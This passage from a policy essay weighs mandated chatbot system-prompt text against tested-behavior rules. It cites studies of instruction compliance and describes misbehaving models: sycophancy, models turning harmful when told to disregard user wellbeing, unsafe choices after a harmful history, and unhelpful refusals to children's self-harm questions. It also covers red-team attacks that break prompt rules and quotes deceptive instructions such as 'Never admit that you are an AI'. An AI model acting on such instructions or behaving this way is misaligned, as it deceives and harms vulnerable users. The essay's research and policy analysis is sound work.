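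The notice requirement is the part of Winters and colleagues' bill closest to an instruction mandate. The June version would require companies to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot before its first output, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks whether it is a real person. The attorney general would supply an example template. A July draft of a bill for Congress, available from the Consumer Federation of America (2026), has the same three triggers. A timer can handle the first two, but the third would often be easiest to meet with a line in the system prompt.

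The June version also moved further toward regulating design. It would require companies to disable features that create an unreasonable risk of compulsive use, emotional dependence or serious harm for users they know, or should know, are minors.

### Medical disclaimers that disappeared

The case for compulsion is stronger if voluntary safeguards weaken over time, and the best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) compiled 500 medical questions, based on what people search for online, about symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They put each question to models from five developers three times and looked for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", but did not count advice to see a doctor.

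| Year of model | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The researchers ran these tests between February and April 2025, so the table compares older and newer models, not answers collected over four years. The 2022 figure covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo. The decline was also less steady than the averages suggest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, which accounts for most of the 2024 average, so most of the other models from that year must have given almost none. Google's 2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave them in only 2.1%.

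Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone gave disclaimers for 69% of X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images, and a simple average of the four 2025 models comes to about 10%, which is still roughly half the 2023 rate.

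The study can't explain the decline because developers don't publish the changes that caused it. For images, more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers, so some developers may have decided that the warnings were no longer worth the annoyance. *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports the researchers' observation that no consistent, enforceable rule required developers to include them.

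A later study found very different results. Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. About 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. The advice was stronger in more urgent cases. GPT-4o rated the answers, and its ratings of a sample showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of two doctors.

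Much of the gap comes from the definition of a disclaimer, since Reis and colleagues counted advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues left out. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the Sharma study, but 89% of its answers in the Reis study contained an explicit or urgent referral. The questions also differed. Every patient in the Reis study described an undiagnosed problem and wanted guidance, which makes a referral more natural.

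Warnings about the models' own limits therefore seem to have largely disappeared from their answers, while advice to see a doctor has remained. This is good evidence that developers will drop a particular warning when no law requires it, but weaker evidence that voluntary safeguards generally weaken over time.

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to be a "non-optional safety feature" in all medical answers and to vary with the seriousness of the case. A model could follow an instruction to vary its disclaimers this way, which a fixed banner under the text box can't do. Although they leave the method open, their proposal is one of the better arguments for mandating instructions.

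### Banning harmful instructions

A narrower rule would let companies write their own prompts but forbid certain instructions, such as "Never admit that you are an AI" or "If the user tries to leave, make them feel guilty". In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Oduro (2026) makes the related recommendation that states ban practices that simulate human presence and restrict designs that discourage users from disengaging. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that July, describes a duty to take reasonable steps against engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally, but the law that passed does not include that duty.

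Both proposals target practices that a company could carry out through training or interface design as well as through a prompt. A ban on instructions would therefore cover only part of the problem, but it has several advantages over required text.

A rule that forbids an instruction depends less on whether models obey than a rule that requires one. A required sentence about self-harm is useful only if the model acts on it, whereas an instruction to deny being an AI is evidence that the company meant to deceive people, even if the model sometimes tells the truth. Breaking the first kind of rule is also harder to excuse. A company that omits a required sentence may have forgotten it or may be using a filter that works better, but a company that includes a forbidden one has to explain why somebody wrote it.

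A ban would also burden fewer harmless products than a compulsory instruction. A crime novelist's editing tool may be worse with a compulsory instruction about self-harm, but it loses nothing if its maker can't instruct it to pose as a human editor. The ban would need an exception for fiction that the user requests, or a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln would have to keep breaking character.

Officials would rarely disagree about the instruction "Never admit that you are an AI", but they would disagree more often about the ideological content that the federal government considered banning from contractors' prompts. Instructions that keep users talking are also harder to classify, because much depends on the wording. "Keep the student chatting for as long as possible" is plainly about engagement, but "End each reply with a question" could be meant to hold a teenager's attention or could simply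 be good tutoring.

### What the case assumes

Required text reduces harm only if models follow it often enough, including late in a long conversation and when the user pushes back. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot. After Governor Newsom signed SB 243, she said that a companion chatbot "will not be able to speak to a child" about suicide. The law does not guarantee this, but it requires operators to maintain a protocol.

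The model must also interpret the sentence roughly as the regulator does. Tech Policy Press's *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* warns that officials interpret phrases such as "be truthful" through a social understanding, while a model responds to patterns from its training. It also notes that changing prompts can have quick and significant effects, but that the models in its two examples needed further adjustments.

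To be useful, notices and disclaimers also have to change what people do. Oduro reports that participants in more than a year of Data & Society research already knew they weren't talking to a human and found comfort in the conversations anyway. If most users are like them, a reminder that the chatbot is an AI gives them little new information.

The arguments about inspection and proof assume that the prompt in the regulator's file is the one that was running when the user was harmed. The argument about undercutting assumes that companies can't cancel a required sentence with another instruction or with training, and that careful companies won't treat the legal minimum as enough.

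## The case against, and the proposal to regulate tested behavior instead

Critics of instruction mandates make two objections. The first is that a company can comply by putting the required text in its prompt, even if its chatbot behaves as before. The second is that a law should specify the result and let companies decide how to achieve it.

A person can accept either objection without the other. Someone who thinks models follow their prompts well might still want the law to judge the homework chatbot by its replies, since the company may know a better way to improve them than a sentence in the prompt. Someone who thinks required sentences are useless might also doubt that a regulator could test for flattery.

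### Required text as theater

Neumann and colleagues present the fullest version of the theater objection. They reviewed documents and did not test any models. They searched an academic database for papers from 2022 to 2025 about system-level instructions, found 923 records, and kept 287 papers after removing duplicates and work that didn't fit. They extracted each paper's claims about what such instructions could achieve and labeled each claim supportive or critical. They also looked for government documents that explicitly address these instructions and found only eight, from Australia, Singapore, the UK, the EU and the US.

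The claims in the papers fall under eight goals, and researchers disagreed about all eight. Six of the goals concern the AI system, and two concern the prompt as a piece of writing.

| Goal | A claim in favor | A claim against |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stating values explicitly can reduce unsafe answers | Models follow built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than values users define |
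| Accessibility | People can change a system by editing plain text | Being able to read the text doesn't help people predict the behavior |
| Adaptability | A prompt can fit a general model to a special task | Models stop applying some rules when the context is long or contains conflicts |
| Performance | Better prompts raise accuracy | Some studies find no measurable effect |
| Stability | Ranking the instructions keeps behavior consistent | Models sometimes follow lower-ranked instructions more reliably than higher-ranked ones |
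| Security | Defensive prompts block many attacks | Attackers often manage to extract the prompt |
| Implementation | Repeated trial and revision produces good prompts | Automatically written prompts can drift from the intended meaning |
| Auditability | Standard evaluations and records make prompts traceable | Findings about one model or wording may not apply to another |

Neumann and colleagues conclude that a company can satisfy a disclosure or documentation rule with a prompt that expresses the right values, whether or not the system acts on them. They call this a "compliance illusion". The homework company could add a warm paragraph about student wellbeing, show it to a school district, and never find out whether it changed any replies. The prompt is also weaker evidence of what a company intends, because a company that expects an inspection may write its prompt to satisfy the inspector.

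Mandating prompts could do more harm than creating some wasted paperwork. Officials who believe they have dealt with a risk may stop looking at it, which Neumann and colleagues describe as a "false sense of control". They also expect regulators to extend the method to other problems. Because editing text is easy, a regulator that has used prompts to address self-harm may next use them for bias or medical advice, without any evidence that they work for those problems. Each new law could add another sentence to the prompt. Some of the papers favor long, specific prompts, while others report better results from short ones.

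Neumann and colleagues find signs of this thinking in the US purchasing memorandum, M-26-04. It mentions system prompts under several kinds of information that agencies may request, but not under model evaluations. They infer that its drafters assumed that reading the prompt is enough. That may be a little harsh, since the memorandum deals separately with tests for bias in a model's answers. But it doesn't clearly require anyone to check whether a disclosed prompt has the effect its wording suggests. The EU code of practice does better by giving the prompt to the model's evaluators. However, it doesn't require version records or a new evaluation when the prompt changes.

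Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, makes a similar complaint about the memorandum's other documents. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) points out that agencies must ask for summary cards about a model or its data, but the memorandum sets no minimum level of detail. The requirement could become a "bureaucratic exercise with generic answers". Any rule that requires a document, whether a prompt or a summary card, therefore risks becoming theater if nobody compares the document with the product.

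The literature review shows that a legislature can't assume a prompt will work just because it reads well, but not that any particular sentence fails. Neumann and colleagues sorted claims and did not estimate failure rates, and a paper about giving a chatbot a persona provides little evidence about whether a chatbot will supply a crisis number. The papers also date from 2025 or earlier, so they concern older models. Neumann and colleagues reply that better models can't solve the problem alone, because a prompt would still only represent the intended constraints. They are right about what counts as evidence, but if later models follow a certain instruction almost every time, the gap between its text and their behavior will matter much less.

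Neumann and colleagues do not want regulators to leave prompts alone. They accept that prompts already affect how millions of people use AI, and they recommend attaching conditions to any textual requirement:

- Companies should document tests of what the instruction does, including how it interacts with the other layers of the prompt stack.
- They should record each version and the reason for each change, so that others can repeat the evaluation.
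- They should set pass marks and meet them before release.
- Nobody should standardize particular words or templates unless the wording has proved robust across different systems.

These conditions would considerably change the rule requiring the self-harm sentence. The homework company would have to show that distressed students actually receive the crisis number, and presumably show this again after its supplier updated the model. Including the sentence would then be one way to pass the test, so it is reasonable to ask why the law should require it.

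### Design, performance and management

Scholars of regulation have debated this choice in other industries for decades. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three kinds of rule by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. A design rule, which they call technology-based, specifies the equipment or methods a company must use. A performance rule specifies the result and lets the company choose the method. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. Each kind could apply to the homework chatbot.

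| Kind of rule | Example | What an inspector would check | How it could become theater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The system prompt must contain the self-harm sentence | The prompt | The model doesn't act on the sentence |
| Performance | At least 99% of test messages expressing suicidal thoughts must receive the crisis number | The replies | The company prepares the chatbot for the test only |
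| Management | The company must list the ways the tutor could fail a distressed student, test its safeguards, record failures and correct them | The plan and the records | The company writes a good plan and doesn't carry it out |

An instruction mandate is a design rule, while a behavior mandate is usually a performance rule. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, describes design and performance standards as two ends of a spectrum, with few rules purely one or the other. California's SB 1119, for instance, combines a list of behaviors to prevent with duties to assess risks and submit to audits.

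In Coglianese and Lazer's theory, design rules work best when companies operate in similar ways and their technology changes slowly, because the government can then find one good method and require it everywhere. Performance rules need results that the government can measure accurately at a reasonable cost. If companies differ widely and results are hard to measure, management-based rules may be the best remaining option, since companies know more than the government about their own operations.

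Chatbots don't meet the condition for design rules, because the products differ widely and a wording that works on this year's model may work differently on the next one. Whether they meet the condition for performance rules depends on the harm. A tester can easily see whether a reply contains a crisis number, but it is much harder to measure whether a teenager has become dependent on a chatbot over six months. A single law may therefore need performance rules for some harms and management-based rules for others.

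Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this theory to AI and favor management-based regulation. They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for fixed design standards or even uniform performance tests. For example, they point out that a model barred from using race as a variable can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, and that the ban could stop developers from looking for the problem. Deleting a bad sentence from a system prompt could similarly fail to stop behavior the model had learned in training.

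They prefer to require companies to identify possible harms, test for them, keep records and keep watching for problems after release, with outside audits where appropriate. They also separate three situations that call for different remedies. A company may have harmful goals that its AI carries out, it may have acceptable goals but give the AI the wrong objective, or the AI may not do what the company wants. An inspector reading the homework chatbot's prompt might spot "keep the student chatting for as long as possible", which is an example of the first situation. The prompt would reveal much less if the company wanted to protect students but the model ignored its instructions.

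Coglianese and Crum do allow some prescriptive rules where the danger is specific and the right response is obvious. For example, they suggest that when a user asks a chatbot how to self-harm, a regulation might require it to respond in a set way, such as by giving crisis hotline information. This is close to the strongest use of an instruction mandate, although the rule would specify the chatbot's response rather than the text of its prompt.

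Management-based rules have a reasonable record elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic pollution in states with laws requiring prevention plans, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to analyze hazards at each stage of production. But those outcomes are easier to count than emotional dependence. Companies can also write plans without carrying them out. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires companies using large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to follow the plans, which are confidential.

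### Connecticut and New York

A rule about results can be very strict. *Unpacking SB5*, a May 2026 alert from the law firm DLA Piper, describes an early version of Connecticut's chatbot bill. It would have banned companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it was reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" any of eight kinds of conduct, including encouraging self-harm and putting validation of a user's beliefs above factual accuracy. Companies could have chosen their own safeguards, but no safeguard would have been a defense if the chatbot could still foreseeably do one of these things.

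A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose a chatbot produces a forbidden reply in one conversation out of 10,000. The probability of at least one such reply in $n$ independent conversations is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

which is over 99% once $n$ reaches 50,000. A popular chatbot would pass that number quickly. A company could improve its safeguards tenfold and still foresee that the chatbot would eventually fail. DLA Piper warned that the rule might function as a ban on providing chatbots to minors, and noted that California's governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2025 partly for that reason.

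As enacted, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires operators to take measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent a list of harmful interactions with minors. It does not use the "capable of" test that Tobey and colleagues' guide to state laws attributes to it. The act covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, and it exempts narrow educational tools used in instructional settings, so the homework tutor would probably fall outside it.

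The new test is easier to satisfy, but it brings back the risk that companies will comply only for show. The chatbot provisions don't define the industry standards. If most companies relied on a few sentences in a system prompt, an operator could argue that its own few sentences met the standard. A demanding standard with regular testing would reduce that risk, so the test's effect depends a good deal on who writes the standard.

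New York has stayed closer to regulating results. Its law defines most of the 12 "unsafe" features by what the chatbot outputs, so even a perfect prompt is not a defense by itself. The attorney general could start a case from a conversation transcript. The text published by the New York State Senate also requires the attorney general to run a website where the public can report suspected violations, and some of those reports may include transcripts.

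The federal purchasing memorandum is weaker on complaints. Hickok notes that reports of bad answers usually go to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them.

### Problems with regulating behavior

A behavior mandate can only be as effective as the tests used to enforce it. In simple cases, running enough tests is manageable because software can send thousands of messages cheaply. If a chatbot's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a regulator needs about 300 tests with no failures. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

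Choosing the messages is harder. The calculation applies only to messages like those in the test, and students may express distress in slang, in Spanish or through a remark about a poem. Some harms develop over weeks of conversation. The tests have to be repeated whenever the company changes the prompt or the supplier changes the model. Somebody also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. If 1,000 students mention suicidal thoughts, a chatbot that fails 1% of the time will leave about ten of them without the crisis number.

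Vague standards are also a problem, because two human graders could easily disagree about whether a reply violates them. New York prohibits "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either term. If a student solves an equation and the tutor replies, "Nicely done, you isolated x correctly," that is accurate feedback. "You have a real gift for algebra," after one correct answer, is probably flattery. "Great question!" could be either, and a tutor that says it 40 times a day is worse than one that says it once. An AI model used as the grader would have to make the same distinctions.

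Connecticut prohibits "excessively praising" a minor only when the praise is intended to extend the interaction. This protects ordinary encouragement, but it requires the state to prove intent. The system prompt is an obvious place to look for evidence, so even a rule that seems to be entirely about behavior can give investigators a reason to read the instructions.

Other terms in the Connecticut law are just as open to interpretation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists "inappropriate emotional dependence" and "evidence-based methods" among those the statute leaves undefined. An instruction mandate gives companies more certainty, since the homework company can easily check whether its prompt contains a required sentence. But that certainty is only about compliance, because the effect of an instruction not to flatter students still depends on what the model treats as flattery.

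Companies can also game the tests. Hickok warns that AI companies can optimize their systems for popular benchmarks while the same problems continue in real use. If the homework company knew that a regulator would send the message "I want to hurt myself", it could make that message always produce the crisis number and do nothing about less direct wording. Keeping the test messages secret and changing them often would help, but companies need to know roughly what the law expects, so a regulator can't keep everything secret.

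Strict behavior rules may push companies into blocking harmless uses. New York can seek a penalty for each violation, while a company faces no penalty for refusing to help a student with an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*. The cheapest way to avoid the risk may be to keep minors out altogether. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council of New York State said in May that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The council represents companies that would have to comply, so it has a reason to predict the worst. Common Sense Media called the bill "a huge victory for kids and families", and some supporters may regard the loss of certain chatbots as a benefit.

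It is also uncertain whether legislators have chosen the right behaviors to regulate. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science identified flattery, humanlike design and features that prolong conversations as likely sources of harm, but found little evidence yet of general causal links between such features and emotional harm. The commission still recommends legislation, because some users have suffered extreme harm and voluntary commitments did little to prevent harms from social media. It also recommends that lawmakers review the effects of any law after it passes.

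### Outside audits and access to data

Supporters of behavior rules usually accept that regulators can't do all this testing alone. They want independent auditors and a legal right for outsiders to see companies' data.

Luca Belli, who co-founded the Twitter team that studied the ethics of the company's algorithms, argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that researchers' access has to be a right, because social media companies let researchers in and then shut them out. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising in 2021. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives researchers a legal route to platforms' data.

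Chatbots are harder to study from outside than social networks were. Researchers can collect public posts, but only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. A black-box test avoids part of this problem because the tester creates the conversation. It shows how the chatbot treats a tester pretending to be 14, but not how often real 14-year-olds mention self-harm or what happens to them after months of use. To learn that, researchers need conversations donated by users or records from the company.

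Belli's model is food law. In the EU, the law, not the manufacturer, defines "safe", companies must document their procedures, and public authorities take samples. A similar chatbot law would combine all three kinds of rule by defining the harm, requiring a plan to prevent it, and requiring tests of the product. Belli contrasts this with the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, both of which rely mainly on companies to assess themselves.

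This answer deals fairly well with the shortage of tests and with gaming, because a company can't easily prepare for an auditor who also sees real conversations. It does less about vagueness, because an auditor still needs a definition of flattery, and a company that hires its own auditor may pick one with a lenient definition. Access to records also creates a privacy problem, as is clear from Belli's own argument, because people tell chatbots secrets they have told nobody else. Regulators would need a way to study teenagers' conversations about suicide without exposing the teenagers.

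Audits are also slow to start, and California's first under SB 1119 may be two years away. A required sentence could be in every system prompt by next week, which is perhaps the best remaining argument for using one as a stopgap.

### Where the positions part

Much of the dispute depends on how reliably models follow instructions. If a required instruction made models give the crisis number in 999 of 1,000 cases, across different models and late in long conversations, mandating the instruction would achieve nearly the same result as mandating the behavior and would cost a small company much less. If it worked in only 900, it could at most supplement other safeguards.

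Neither required text nor required behavior guarantees that people are helped, although critics of required text sometimes write as if this were a problem only for their opponents. A behavior mandate ensures that the message appears, but a chatbot could pass every test for giving out the crisis number while few students called it.

An inspector checking a required prompt may not know whether the prompt on file is the one in use. A tester sees real replies, but only to the messages in the test. The two sides disagree about whether a regulator is more likely to catch a company that undercuts a required sentence in its prompt or one that prepares for a test.

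They also disagree about what governments have the legal power to require. An instruction mandate controls what a company writes. Regulating behavior instead may restrict what the company's chatbot tells users, so it doesn't necessarily avoid a constitutional challenge in the United States. DLA Piper expected that Connecticut's proposed rule against putting validation above factual accuracy might face a First Amendment challenge and claims of political bias.

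## Do models do what the instructions say?

Current models follow their system prompts most of the time, but the rate depends heavily on the model, the rule and what the user wants. Neumann and colleagues categorized claims from papers published up to 2025. Newer experiments measure failure rates directly, mostly on models from late 2025 and 2026. None of them tested an instruction like the homework company's self-harm rule by counting how often students got the crisis number, so the evidence on that instruction is indirect.

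### What a safety instruction adds

One line about the audience in a system prompt can change a model's answers considerably. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, 2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask about subjects such as self-harm, bullying and online privacy. They put the questions to 13 models, first with no sign that a child was asking and then with the system instruction "You are a helpful assistant responding to a child aged 7–11." Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for safety, suitability for the age group, emotional support and similar qualities.

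The line raised the average score by 1.67 points. The models' averages ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 without it and all exceeded 3.8 with it, with the best reaching 4.98. A child psychologist reviewed the questions and the grading criteria, but nobody checked the AI grader's scores directly against experts' scores.

Much of this gain probably comes from telling the model that the user is a child. Without that information, the model will answer as if to an adult, which may be a reasonable guess. So the experiment shows that models use a fact in the system prompt, which is easier than obeying a rule that the user dislikes.

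The self-harm questions are the closest match to the homework company's problem. When models had no sign that the user was a child, they refused to help without giving adequate guidance in about 84% of their answers to these questions. A required sentence could address that failure by telling the model what to offer. An instruction that only prohibited discussing self-harm might make the failure more common.

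Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports a similar effect on KORA, a benchmark covering 25 kinds of risk to children. Testers ran each model twice, once normally and once after telling it the age of the child it was talking to. All 32 models improved, by 26 points on average. The two areas that matter most for the homework chatbot improved less. Psychological and emotional safety rose by only 14 points, and educational integrity, which includes not doing a child's homework for them, rose by 21 points but remained low.

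A model may also be told that the user is a teenager and fail to act on it. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) tested six models by telling them the user was a teen and giving them 118 requests. Of these, 43 were openly about substance use or sex, and the other 75 asked for films or TV shows to watch. Qwen3.5-27B, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba, answered all the openly risky requests appropriately but gave unsuitable answers to 80% of the film and TV requests, often recommending titles rated for adults. The gap in unsuitable answers between the two groups of requests was 54 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and 48 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

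Misra and colleagues then replaced one word in each film request, so that a student asked for an "explicit" or "naughty" movie. Inappropriate answers became less common in five of the six models, by up to 57 points, mainly because the models refused more often. The models seem to react partly to alarming words as well as to who is asking. That is a worrying sign for a student who writes "I don't want to be here any more", which contains no alarming word. But an unsuitable film is a much smaller harm than a missed crisis, and the models had received only a fact about the user, not a rule such as "recommend only films suitable for teenagers", which might have worked better.

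General instructions to behave well may do nothing for a specific problem. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that keep notes about users from earlier conversations. Its flattery questions measure whether a model defers to a belief in those notes when it should answer objectively. The researchers replaced a system prompt based on ChatGPT's with ones modeled on Claude's and Gemini's, using five models and 50 questions of each type, and found no systematic effect. With each prompt, GPT-5.2 failed 58% of the flattery questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast failed all of them.

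Those rates make the models' answers look worse than they typically are, because the benchmark counts a question as failed if any of three attempts goes wrong. The null result covers only three general-purpose prompts, none written to fix this problem. Still, it suggests that a regulator shouldn't give a company much credit for having a long, polished system prompt.

Changing what reached the model reduced flattery more than changing the general prompt did. When Pulipaka and colleagues used software to pass on only the notes most closely related to the question, the average rate of flattery failures fell from 88% to 14%. But the strictest filter also removed so many useful notes that the failure rate on questions that needed them rose from 20% to 97%.

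Instructions can also make models behave worse. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* describes HumaneBench, which tested 15 models in 800 situations, such as a teenager's worries about body image. Most models did better when told to protect the user's wellbeing, but two-thirds turned to harmful behavior when told to disregard it. Only four continued to behave well under the second instruction. The news site ForkLog lists them as GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

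This strengthens the case for banning certain instructions, such as "keep the student chatting for as long as possible", because harmful instructions evidently affect many models. A company that chose one of the four resistant models would be less able to misuse it.

### When the user asks for the opposite

A student who wants the answer to question 4 will try to get the tutor to break its instructions, and models differ enormously in how they respond. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) introduced VSYS-Bench, a test of 16 models that can process images. Each of its 2,258 cases combines a question about a picture with a rule in the system message, such as adopting a persona or using a certain format. Every case has two versions, one where the user's request is compatible with the rule and one where the user explicitly contradicts it. The table shows how often some of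 the models followed the rule.

| Model | User's request is compatible | User contradicts the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34.8% | 19.1% |

GPT-5.4 did almost equally well in both versions, so user opposition explains very little of its failure rate. It broke about one rule in six even when nobody objected. Some rules were hard to follow. For example, a model might have to locate every object in a picture before answering, which is much harder than giving out a phone number.

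Of the Qwen3-VL models, the largest followed rules best when the user cooperated and worst when the user didn't. Yeo and Kim suggest that its greater skill at following users' instructions made it less likely to follow the system message. This matters for a law that covers small companies, because a company can download such a model and run it without a message from the developer to reinforce the company's own prompt.

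Adding rules also made the models less accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 83.1% of the picture questions correctly under a default prompt but only 52.4% when it had to follow an added rule that the user didn't oppose. Every model lost between 30% and 70% of its accuracy. An instruction that applies only when a student mentions self-harm should interfere much less with algebra than a rule about the format of every answer. Still, legislators who want to add a sentence for each new concern can't assume that the extra text won't reduce accuracy.

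Models do somewhat better with rules that don't involve pictures. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations five times each, using system prompts with rules on subjects such as forbidden topics, confidential data and which tools the model could use. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, models followed the prompt 84.6% of the time on average. They followed restrictions on tools least often. Across all the conflicts in the benchmark, including those where the conflicting text came from a tool, the configurations' scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

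The average is below 900 in 1,000 and the best configuration is well below 999, the two figures that divide critics and supporters of required text. Models released since then may do better. The test also favors cases where the user's request conflicts with the instructions. A distressed student usually doesn't demand that the chatbot withhold the crisis number, so models may follow a self-harm instruction more often than these averages suggest. Students will push back more against an instruction not to flatter them or write their essays.

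Developers can raise these rates with training. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini further on conflicting instructions, using simple rules that a program could grade. On conversations unlike those in the training, its success rate when a deployer's instructions conflicted with a user's rose from 83% to 95%. In the test where a tutor has to protect a secret answer, it reached 99%. With a safety policy in its system prompt, the retrained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of difficult cases, compared with 6.6% for the original. After the training, graders preferred its ordinary chat answers slightly less often.

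Training didn't improve how often the model gave priority to the right instructions when OpenAI's own system message conflicted with the deployer's. The rate was 86% both before and after. If a law required the developer to supply the self-harm sentence, and a deployer's prompt told the chatbot to stay cheerful and avoid dark subjects, the two could conflict, and the model might not follow the required sentence in a noticeable share of conversations.

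Deliberate attacks are harder for models to withstand than ordinary disagreement. Paid testers eventually got the original model to break its rules in 36% of their assigned tasks. They succeeded against the retrained model in 12%, or 7% when a second model also checked the replies.

Larger models don't necessarily follow the system message more closely. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions about formatting, word choice and style. Some favored the system message, some favored the user, and others favored neither. The system message had more influence on larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family, but less on larger Qwen3-VL models. Training probably explains more of these differences than size does.

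*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides compliance into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, working out which ones still apply after any conflict, and writing a reply that follows them. The homework chatbot could fail to notice that a gloomy remark triggers the self-harm instruction. It could notice but decide that the student's "don't send me a hotline" takes priority. Or it could reach the right decision and then write a sympathetic paragraph that leaves out the hotline number. Clearer wording in the law would help mostly with the first failure, while the other two depend more on training.

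Training has also concentrated on a narrow kind of conflict. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), existing training sets lack cases in which the system prompt sets a goal incompatible with the user's, and current models do not handle such cases well. With an AI tutor, for example, the company wants the student to learn and the student wants to be finished. This is harder to resolve than a conflict over whether the answer may contain a certain word, because almost every reply that serves one goal works against the other.

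### Long conversations

A failure rate that looks small for one reply can become large over a conversation. If a model follows a rule with probability $p$ in each turn, and the turns are independent, the probability of at least one lapse in $n$ turns is

$$1-p^n$$

A model that complies in 99% of turns has about a 63% chance ($1-0.99^{100}$) of at least one lapse in 100 turns. At 99.9% compliance, the chance is about 10%. Keeping it below 5% would require compliance in about 99.95% of turns.

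The number of turns in which a model could break a rule depends on the rule. A rule never to claim to be human applies to every reply, while the self-harm sentence applies only when a student says something that triggers it. If that happens twice in 100 turns and the model follows the instruction 99% of the time, the chance of at least one lapse is about 2%.

It is unrealistic to assume that failures are independent, because turns in the same conversation share a user, a prompt and a subject. If the model misreads a student's slang once, it will probably misread it again. The model also sees its own earlier replies, so after breaking a rule once it may follow that example and break it again.

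Such clustering can greatly change the result. Suppose lapses still occur in 1% of turns overall, but all of them fall in 2% of conversations, where the model fails in half its turns. About 2% of 100-turn conversations would then contain a lapse, instead of 63%, but each of those would contain around 50. If the affected conversations are spread randomly, the product is much safer than the 63% figure suggests. If they are the ones with the most distressed students, the overall rate of 1% greatly understates how often the model fails those students. A regulator would therefore need failure rates per conversation and for particular groups of users, as well as per turn.

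Compliance could also decline as a conversation continues. Yeo and Kim cite 2024 research that found a system message loses influence over time. Newer evidence is mixed. Arif and colleagues had a model play a child who asked five questions in a row, some meant to push the chatbot gradually toward an unsuitable explanation. Telling the chatbot the child's age raised the quality of its answers throughout but didn't significantly slow their decline. The decline came mainly from more generic refusals and less emotional support, not from more harmful content. Several of the stronger models were fairly stable.

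Pulipaka and colleagues placed their questions at the end of conversations with three to five user messages. Failure rates for flattery and for irrelevant use of personal information stayed close to those for single questions, even when the earlier messages were about something else.

*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes a study in which Kariyappa and Suh inserted up to eight harmless turns between a system instruction and a conflicting request. All these conversations are much shorter than those at issue in the Raine lawsuit, so they give little idea of whether an instruction still works after several hundred messages.

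The evidence is better on whether past bad behavior affects the next choice. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which three harmful decisions had already been made, and asked each model to choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and some others always chose a safe option, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe one 76% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 48% of the time.

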